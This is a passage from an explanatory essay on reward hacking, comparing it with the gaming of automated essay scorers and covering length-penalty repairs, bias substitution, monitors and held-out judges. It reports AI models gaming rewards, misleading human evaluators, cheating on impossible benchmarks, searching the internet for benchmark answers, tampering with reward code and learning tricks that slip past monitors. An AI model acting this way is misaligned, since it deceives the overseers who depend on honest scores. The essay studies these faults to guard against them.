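The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but with the stronger penalty, the policy answered far fewer open-ended questions correctly and became slightly more confident. Training without the penalty caused neither change. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed both.

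Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to the reward model giving hedged answers lower scores. A length penalty also discourages hedges, because they add words. This may well explain why confidence rose, but it rose by only 4 points, while accuracy fell by 15. Most of the overconfidence therefore came from the fall in accuracy, and it is not obvious why removing hedges would cause that. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether confidence influenced the reward more after the penalty.

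The form of the penalty, a fixed deduction of the kind Li and colleagues criticize, may be partly responsible. In their experiments, such deductions lowered task rewards at every strength they tried. The penalty may also have removed useful words, because training capped answers at 256 tokens and left the unpenalized policy little room to become verbose. Results varied widely between runs, and at λ = 8 the 95 percent interval for accuracy on open questions was 29 to 52 percent. The experiment clearly shows that a length penalty can do hidden harm, but it is weaker evidence that the harm came from the policy turning to a second bias.

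Other evidence makes substitution plausible in general. An independent audit of the same reward model tested 17 features and found 10 that raised the reward although an AI judge disliked them, including triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from an official. A policy that can no longer gain from length therefore has other features to exploit. When other researchers applied the same kind of length penalty to different models, the policy's remaining fault was excessive caution and refusal, almost the opposite of overconfidence. They did not measure whether the penalty caused this fault, but the contrast suggests that the new problem may be hard to predict.

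A preference for brevity might also favor sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 answers by eight language models to Reddit posts about a conflict in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the post. In their training experiment, however, sycophancy did not change significantly.

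### Why a fixed set of answers cannot settle the question

Lamparth and colleagues classify the result of a repair by comparing the policy trained on the repaired reward with the policy trained on the original. They check whether true quality changed and whether the policy's answers changed in some other feature that does not itself contribute to quality.

| True quality | No other such feature changed | Another such feature changed |
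|---|---|---|
| Improved | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Unchanged | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Worsened | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

They add a separate category for repairs whose result depends on which answers the developer used to estimate the bias. For example, a length correction might succeed when it is based on an AI judge's preferences but overcorrect when it is based on human preferences.

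Developers usually check a repaired reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from such a set can always distinguish a successful repair from substitution or overcorrection, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in it.

The proof uses an answer with three features: length, confidence and quality. On the fixed set, the three features are unrelated. The original reward is their sum, and the repair removes length:

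original reward = length + confidence + quality

repaired reward = confidence + quality

Suppose four developers each use this reward model with a different starting model. The fixed set, the original reward and the repaired reward are the same for all of them, so any score calculated from these is also the same. The starting models differ only in how the features correlate in their answers. One may write long answers that tend to be good, while another may ramble on questions it can't answer correctly.

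If the features are normally distributed, the exact formula for the best policy gives a simple result. Rewarding a feature also raises any other feature that tends to accompany it in the starting model's answers. When the developer stops rewarding length, those side effects disappear:

change in quality = −(covariance of length and quality) / β

change in confidence = −(covariance of length and confidence) / β

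With β at 1, the four cases come out as follows:

| Covariance of length and confidence | Covariance of length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.3 | Harmful bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The same repair improves quality if the starting model's long answers tended to be bad, and harms it if they tended to be good. The fixed set contains no information about which is the case. Adding more answers, harder comparisons or more measured features would not help as long as the answers still came from sources other than the starting model.

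In the case of harmful substitution, confidence goes down. The classification counts a change in either direction, so a repair can be labeled harmful substitution even when the policy exploits the second feature less than before. A developer therefore also needs to know whether each feature increased or decreased.

The theorem shows that fixed sets can mislead, but they can still be useful. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of error. Accuracy on a fixed benchmark had a rank correlation of .75 with the results of best-of-n selection and .61 with the results of reinforcement learning. With a moderate KL penalty, the correlation for reinforcement learning rose to .67. A developer can reasonably use such a benchmark to rule out bad reward models, but not to confirm that a repair worked.

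The proof also depends on the fixed set being different from the starting model's own answers. If the developer samples answers from the starting model, they can weight each one using the formula for the best policy to estimate how the trained policy will behave. This estimate becomes unreliable when training leads to answers that the starting model rarely writes, which are often the ones that matter most for reward hacking.

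Lamparth and colleagues prove that comparing the two trained policies is enough to identify the result, given measures of true quality and of every relevant feature. In practice, developers can measure only the features they think of, and they need an independent measure of quality, such as new human ratings.

### What 30 published repairs reported

Lamparth and colleagues then checked 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning. None reported enough to show that its mitigation succeeded by this standard.

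- Five showed quality falling in at least one setting. For two of them, including the method of Fein and colleagues, this evidence came from the new tests by Lamparth and colleagues.
- Twelve reported that policies improved but did not measure changes across a stated set of other biases, so the improvement could have come with a new problem.
- Thirteen did not provide the evidence needed to decide either way.

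One of the five was a length penalty for DPO. On a summarization task, it lowered the share of comparisons won from about 56 to 45 percent at one training setting. Lamparth and colleagues estimate that this drop was statistically significant, though the original paper had described it as not significant.

The survey shows that evidence is missing, not that all 30 repairs failed. The standard is hard to meet, because almost any change in training will slightly alter some other feature, and researchers have to decide how small a change they can ignore. Still, no surveyed work had measured the policy's confidence, one of the features that changed in the length penalty experiment. Checking a few likely substitutes, such as length, confidence and sycophancy, would take little compute compared with training the policy.

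### The same problem in essay scorers

Lamparth and colleagues did not study essay scorers, so applying their result here is an inference. But essay scoring meets the conditions they describe. Essay length correlates with other surface features, such as the number of connectives, and those features also accompany good writing.

Developers can create a new weakness when they remove a feature from an essay scorer and refit the weights. Suppose length correlates 0.7 with human marks, connectives correlate 0.8 with length, and connectives are related to marks only through length. Connectives then correlate 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 with marks. If the regression includes both features, length gets a weight of 0.7 and connectives get 0, because they add no information. If the developers remove length and run the regression again, connectives get a weight of 0.56. A student who adds two standard deviations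 of "however" and "therefore" without changing the essay's length or quality gains nothing before length is removed and 1.12 standard deviations afterward.

The NAEP study offers a partial parallel. After one of its committees reduced the weight on word count, the scores correlated even more strongly with essay length than before, apparently because other features that reflect length had partly replaced it. The students had not written for the new formula, so the study cannot show whether they would have exploited it.

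The proof about fixed sets suggests a further risk. Suppose ETS removed word count and tested the new formula on essays from a 25-minute exam, where longer essays often contain more developed ideas. The results might not hold for students who have three days to write or whose teachers have told them which features still count. Agreement with human raters on the old essays would be the same whichever students the formula went on to score. A student would probably take longer than a policy to find the new weakness, but a coaching company could teach it to thousands of others.

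## Human raters, warning flags and held-out tests

Testing organizations combine better scoring formulas with other safeguards against gaming. On important tests, a person usually reads the essay too, and software flags essays that the machine may have misjudged. Researchers also try tricks on a scorer before it goes into use, and test makers keep questions secret. These safeguards don't fix the scorer's faults, so they help only while they remain reliable, and training a language model against them can weaken them faster than students can.

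### A human reader beside the machine

In *E-rater as a Quality Control on Human Scores*, Monaghan and Bridgeman (2005) describe how ETS scored GRE essays using only human readers. Two trained readers scored each essay on a six-point scale. If their scores differed by more than one point, a third reader resolved the difference. Otherwise, ETS averaged the two scores. Each candidate wrote two essays, so scoring one candidate took at least four readings. Candidates wrote more than 1.3 million GRE essays in 2012, according to Zhang (2013) in *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays*.

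E-rater can take over part of this work in two ways. In *check scoring*, one person scores the essay and e-rater scores it in the background. If the scores are close enough, the human score stands. If they are not, a second person reads the essay, and only human scores count toward the result. In *contributory scoring*, the result is a weighted average of the human and machine scores, and more people read the essay if the two scores differ by more than a preset limit.

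Bridgeman compared these methods using 5,950 people who had taken the GRE writing test twice. He used their scores from one occasion to predict their scores from the other, which had at least four human ratings. The table shows how often the predictions were close.

| Scoring of each essay | Within half a point | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 76.6% | 94.0% |
| One person | 72.9% | 92.5% |
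| One person, with e-rater as a check | 75.5% | 93.9% |
| One person averaged with e-rater | 77.7% | 94.2% |

Check scoring needed a second person only about 15 percent of the time, but at the half-point level it gave about 70 percent of the benefit of having a second reader for every essay. Averaging in e-rater's score did slightly better than a second reader. These results are good evidence about ordinary candidates, because the scores Bridgeman was trying to predict came from people. But a habit of writing at length could explain part of the agreement, as it could for e-rater's consistency across a student's essays.

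Suppose an essay deserves a 3 and the human reader gives it a 3, but padding raises e-rater's score to 4. If only a gap of more than one point triggers another reading, the essay gets a 3 under check scoring and a 3.5 under an equally weighted average. If padding raises e-rater's score to 6, a second person reads the essay, and under a rule that then drops the machine score, the padding gains the candidate nothing. A candidate who inflates only e-rater's score can therefore gain at most e-rater's weight multiplied by the permitted gap, which is half a point here.

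In 2013, Zhang reported that ETS used check scoring for the GRE and contributory scoring for the TOEFL. Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017) then argued for contributory scoring in *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section*. The admissions consultancy Inspira Advantage (2026) says the GRE now works this way, with ETS averaging the human and e-rater scores if they closely agree and two human scores if they don't. Gaming e-rater can therefore raise a GRE result slightly, and e-rater's other errors can affect it too. Perelman notes, for example, that e-rater gives African American candidates lower scores than human readers do.

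ETS also tested check scoring with a faulty machine. In *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine* (2014), Breyer, Attali and colleagues biased e-rater to imitate the effect of training it on less able candidates. This raised the need for further human readings by 5 to 8 percent, and the final scores agreed more closely with all-human scoring, presumably because people did more of the reading. Check scoring protects against a faulty machine only if a person reads every essay and isn't fooled by the same trick.

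### Fresh human labels during training

The closest practice in model training is to have people label the policy's current answers, but they cannot read every answer. The small training run in the earlier example produced about 150,000. If a careful reading takes five minutes, one person can read about 80 answers in a working day, and ten people can read 8,000 in two weeks, or about 5 percent of the run. In a run a hundred times as large, they could read only about 0.05 percent in the same time. The policy would also have changed long before the labels arrived.

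A developer who only wants to know the average quality needs far fewer. A random sample of 400 answers, half a day's work for those ten people, estimates the share of bad answers to within about five percentage points. But if a trick appears in one answer in a thousand, the sample has only a 33 percent chance of including an example.

People may also fail to recognize the trick when they see it. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem with memorized essays in an English test run by the testing company Pearson. Raters who met a memorized passage for the first time tended to give the writer the benefit of the doubt, and recognized it only after reading nearly the same words several times.

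Akter and colleagues collected human judgments at ten points during training and measured how closely the AI judge's scores followed them. Their system raised an alarm when the correlation dropped by much more than its normal variation. This happened at the fourth point with GPT-4 as the judge and at the third with Llama 3 70B. Across all their experiments, the alarm typically came three points before people began to prefer other answers to the policy's, which would give a developer time to stop. They say the system needs no new human labels after an initial calibration, but it is hard to see how anyone could track a correlation with human judgments without collecting more of them.

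Human labels lose much of their value if training makes the policy better at persuading the labelers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues found that their models became better at convincing evaluators that wrong answers were right after training on human feedback. The evaluators had only a few minutes for each answer, so the finding applies best to quick labeling, and the models are now old.

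This is hard to notice because approval can rise even when accuracy doesn't. Suppose evaluators approve 90 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of wrong ones, and half of a policy's answers are correct. They will approve 60 percent overall. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that evaluators approve half of them, overall approval rises to 70 percent, though still only half the answers are correct. Collecting more labels of the same kind would only measure the false improvement more precisely. To detect the wrong answers, evaluators would need more time or a source to check them against.

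In the experiments by Akter and colleagues, by contrast, people liked the answers less as training went on. Those policies learned to score well with an AI judge, but readers can see when a summary is padded. Human labels are therefore likely to stay more reliable during training when readers can check the quality directly than when they have to trust the writer. The labels also stop being independent once the developer uses them to train the next reward model.

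### Flags for odd essays

E-rater has *advisories* that flag an essay when its score may be unreliable. According to Perelman, they cover repetition, off-topic essays, copying from the question, unusual length, and structures the program cannot parse. On important tests, ETS usually sends a flagged essay to a person. An early version of e-rater showed the need for such flags when it gave its highest score to an essay that repeated several paragraphs 37 times. Human raters gave that essay the lowest score, as Zhang recounts. *Evaluating the Advisory Flags and Machine Scoring Difficulty* (Zhang, Chen and Ruan, 2016) found that some flags predicted disagreement with human raters more consistently than others.

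The advisory for BABEL's nonsense essays uses the same features that e-rater uses to score essays, but it works because it treats them differently. In the scoring formula, rarer words add to the score. Cahill and colleagues trained the advisory on both BABEL's and students' essays, so it could learn what values students' essays normally have. BABEL's words were so rare that the two sets of essays did not overlap at all on this feature.

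The advisory made no mistakes on 41,260 held-out essays, about half of them generated by BABEL. In a larger set of real essays from five writing tasks, it flagged 90, or about one in 4,800. The paper's abstract reports only the 76 flagged in one of the tasks. Human raters had found 58 of the 90 unscorable, given 31 a score of 1, and given one a 2, so the false alarms did almost no harm. Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that an essay mixing some nonsense with reasonable text might be harder to catch.

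Pearson's test has too many questions for anyone to memorize an essay on each, so some candidates memorize a template with gaps for the topic. One template begins, "One of the most conspicuous trends of today's world is a colossal upsurge." To flag these essays, Samant and colleagues wrote software that finds the parts of an essay that match known templates or the question, then measures how much of the candidate's own writing remains. On 106 test essays, it flagged 32 of the 55 that relied heavily on templates (58 percent) and none of the other 51. With so few essays, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 6 percent.

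The detection rate fell steadily after the flag went into use. Online advisers told candidates that the "algorithm had changed," and candidates moved to templates not yet on Pearson's list. Each update to the flag raised the detection rate again for a while. The advice also began to improve, as advisers increasingly told candidates in videos that a template alone would not get a high score, and that they had to write on the topic, in correct English, and put more than single words in the gaps. Learning some English may become the easiest way to get a high score if the flag makes enough tricks not worth using.

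### When a monitor's output becomes part of the reward

Developers use similar software, called *monitors*, to look for reward hacking. Akter and colleagues combined three. One is the alarm based on human judgments. Another checks whether an answer loses points when its layout changes, and the third looks for correct answers with invalid reasoning. In 1,200 cases that people had labeled, about 72 percent of the answers flagged by the combined system were really gamed, and it caught 75 percent of the gamed answers. (The paper's headline figures, 74 and 79 percent, match its results for summaries judged by GPT-4, the condition in which the system did best.)

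These rates would be much less useful if gaming were rare. People found gaming in about 17 percent of the labeled cases, and the false alarm rate was about 6 percent. If only 1 percent of answers were gamed, eight out of nine flags would be wrong. ETS can tolerate false alarms because a flag only sends the essay to a person, but a developer with thousands of flagged answers may have nobody to read them.

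Subtracting points automatically from every flagged answer makes the monitor part of the grader. The policy can then raise its reward either by gaming less or by gaming in ways that the monitor misses. Akter and colleagues' layout test caught 76 percent of the gaming that relied on formatting, but only 14 percent of confidently stated falsehoods, 12 percent of sycophantic answers and 18 percent of invented citations.

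Suppose each trick adds one point and each flag subtracts three. A policy that relies on formatting loses 1.3 points on average, while one that states falsehoods confidently gains 0.6. An honest answer loses an average of 0.2 because of false alarms. Training would therefore move the policy from bullet points to confident falsehoods, which are worse. To make the falsehoods less rewarding than honesty, the developer would have to raise the penalty above 12 points, and the average honest answer would then lose almost 0.8.

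Penalties can still help if they target the right fault. Akter and colleagues responded to a monitor's flags by cutting the score of exploitative answers by 20 percent, changing judges at random or filtering the training data. Human raters then preferred the policy's answers in 60.4 percent of comparisons, up from 52.1 percent. The correlation between judge and human scores stayed at .82 instead of falling to .61. When they tested the monitor against gaming designed to evade it, only 66 percent of its flags were correct, but additional defenses raised this to 78 percent.

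Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) reported similar figures in an earlier study of games and simulated robots, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*. They reduced hacking by up to 54.6 percent in controlled experiments but expected a smaller reduction in practice, partly because systems would adapt to the monitors. The 2026 paper by Akter and colleagues reports on the same labeled episodes, so the two papers' results are not independent.

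Pearson's candidates needed time to hear about a new template and memorize it. A policy gets new rewards at every update, so it could adapt to the monitor within a single run. The developer can avoid this by keeping the monitor's output out of the reward and using it only to decide when to stop or what to inspect. Repeating runs until one raises no alarms still involves some selection, but choosing among ten runs involves far less than training on every answer.

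### Altering texts to find what a grader rewards

ETS has patented the kind of test that Higgins and Heilman ran on three open-source programs. In *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines* (2019), Higgins, Bejar and colleagues combine a scorer's scores from before and after an alteration into a single measure of how susceptible it is to that alteration.

For example, a program might add ten academic words to each of 1,000 essays that the scorer marks in whole points. If 250 essays gain a point and the rest stay the same, the average gain is 0.25 points. The average alone can be misleading, because a trick that helps only essays just below a passing mark may matter a lot to the students who wrote them. People also have to read some of the altered essays to confirm that the added words didn't improve them.

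The layout test by Akter and colleagues applies the same idea to answers written by a policy. A program makes five versions of an answer with a different form, for instance by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headings, while keeping the meaning and almost the same length. It makes five more that keep the form but paraphrase the content or extract the main information. The AI judge scores them all, and the following ratio shows how much of the answer's score seems to come from its form:

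share due to form = loss from changing form / (loss from changing form + loss from changing content)

The test flags an answer when the ratio is above about 0.6. In one example, a clear summary lost 0.08 when its form changed and 0.15 when its content changed, so the ratio was 0.35. The judge gave this summary 8.1 out of 10 and people gave it 7.9. A repetitive summary full of bullet points lost 0.31 when its form changed and gained 0.12 when its content changed. The judge gave it 8.2, but people gave it only 5.1.

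For the repetitive summary, the ratio is 1.6, although Akter and colleagues say that it always lies between 0 and 1. The ratio is sure to stay in that range only when both changes lower the score. A more basic problem is that a good paraphrase keeps the meaning, so a perfect judge would score it the same as the original. A small drop in score after paraphrasing is therefore weak evidence that the judge ignores content. Deleting a key fact or replacing it with a false one would test this better. The changes in form were also imperfect, since people agreed only 87 percent of the time that an altered version was equivalent to the original.

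Despite these problems, the test seems to detect something more general than a fixed list of formatting tricks. Akter and colleagues tried three kinds of alteration, such as reordering sentences, that they had not used to set the threshold. The whole system's combined score for precision and recall fell only from .734 to .709.

A stress test of a fixed scorer stays informative as long as candidates use the tricks it covers, which may be years. A policy can switch to an untested trick during a single training run, so a test done once before training soon goes out of date. Akter and colleagues partly address this by altering the policy's own answers at each stage. This shows when the policy has begun to depend on formatting, but a policy that invents citations will mostly pass.

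### Questions that nobody has prepared for

Changing the questions is the oldest defense against memorized answers. In the BABEL study, ETS drew on 434 questions for its five writing tasks. Pearson's large pool of questions made memorized essays impractical, but candidates turned to templates that fit any question. New prompts can likewise reveal that a policy has memorized answers, but padding and a confident tone raise scores on almost any prompt, so the score on the new prompts will be inflated too.

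Koretz and Anton Béguin proposed another method, *self-monitoring assessments*. These tests include *audit items*, which cover the same skills as the usual questions but in a form that coaching has not targeted. Suppose a school's students improve by 12 points on the usual questions over three years but by only 4 on the audit items, while schools with little test preparation improve by 4 on both. The 8-point difference is an estimate of score inflation. Comparing state tests with NAEP follows the same logic, but with audit items students have the same reason to try hard on both sets of questions because they don't know which is which. Once teachers learn to recognize the audit items, they can coach for those too, so the test makers have to keep replacing them.

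NIST describes a similar test for language models, in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks, so any model that passed must have cheated. Some leading models cheated in a majority of cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. These tasks don't require a second judge to decide whether an answer was good. For written answers, a developer could ask for a summary of a book that does not exist. If a confident summary received a high score, that would reveal a fault in both the policy and its grader.

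Most writing has no such built-in check, so developers use a *held-out judge*, a reward model or AI judge that plays no part in training. Jia and colleagues used one to discover that their model's longer creative writing was worse. The judge has to score new answers from the current policy, because a fixed set of answers cannot always show whether a repair has worked, as Lamparth and colleagues proved.

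A held-out judge is a useful check only to the extent that its errors are independent of the training judge's. Suppose training raises the policy's score from the training judge by 2 points, of which 1 is real improvement and 1 is error. If the held-out judge's errors are equally large but unrelated, its score will rise by the true 1 point on average. If the errors correlate at .6, its score will rise by 1.6 points on average, and the developer will conclude that 80 percent of the gain was real instead of half. As with ensembles, this is a risk whenever the judges learned from similar human choices. Careful human readers or a check of the facts would make better held-out measures than another model of the same kind.

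All these tests also need ordinary security. NIST reports that Scale AI caught models searching the internet for the answers to benchmark questions. Blocking access to Hugging Face, where many benchmarks were available, lowered the models' performance by about 15 percent. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, models found information about later versions of the code in the project's records. The remedy is to keep the answers out of the models' reach. Shihab and colleagues also used checksums, which change when somebody edits a file, to detect tampering with the reward program.

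Schools can threaten punishment, such as canceling a score, which may deter students who have never cheated. During training, a penalty affects the policy only after the policy produces an answer that a monitor flags. The closest equivalent to canceling a score is to discard the run and return to an earlier version of the model. That removes what the policy has learned since then, but the policy may learn the same trick in the next run unless the developer also changes the reward.
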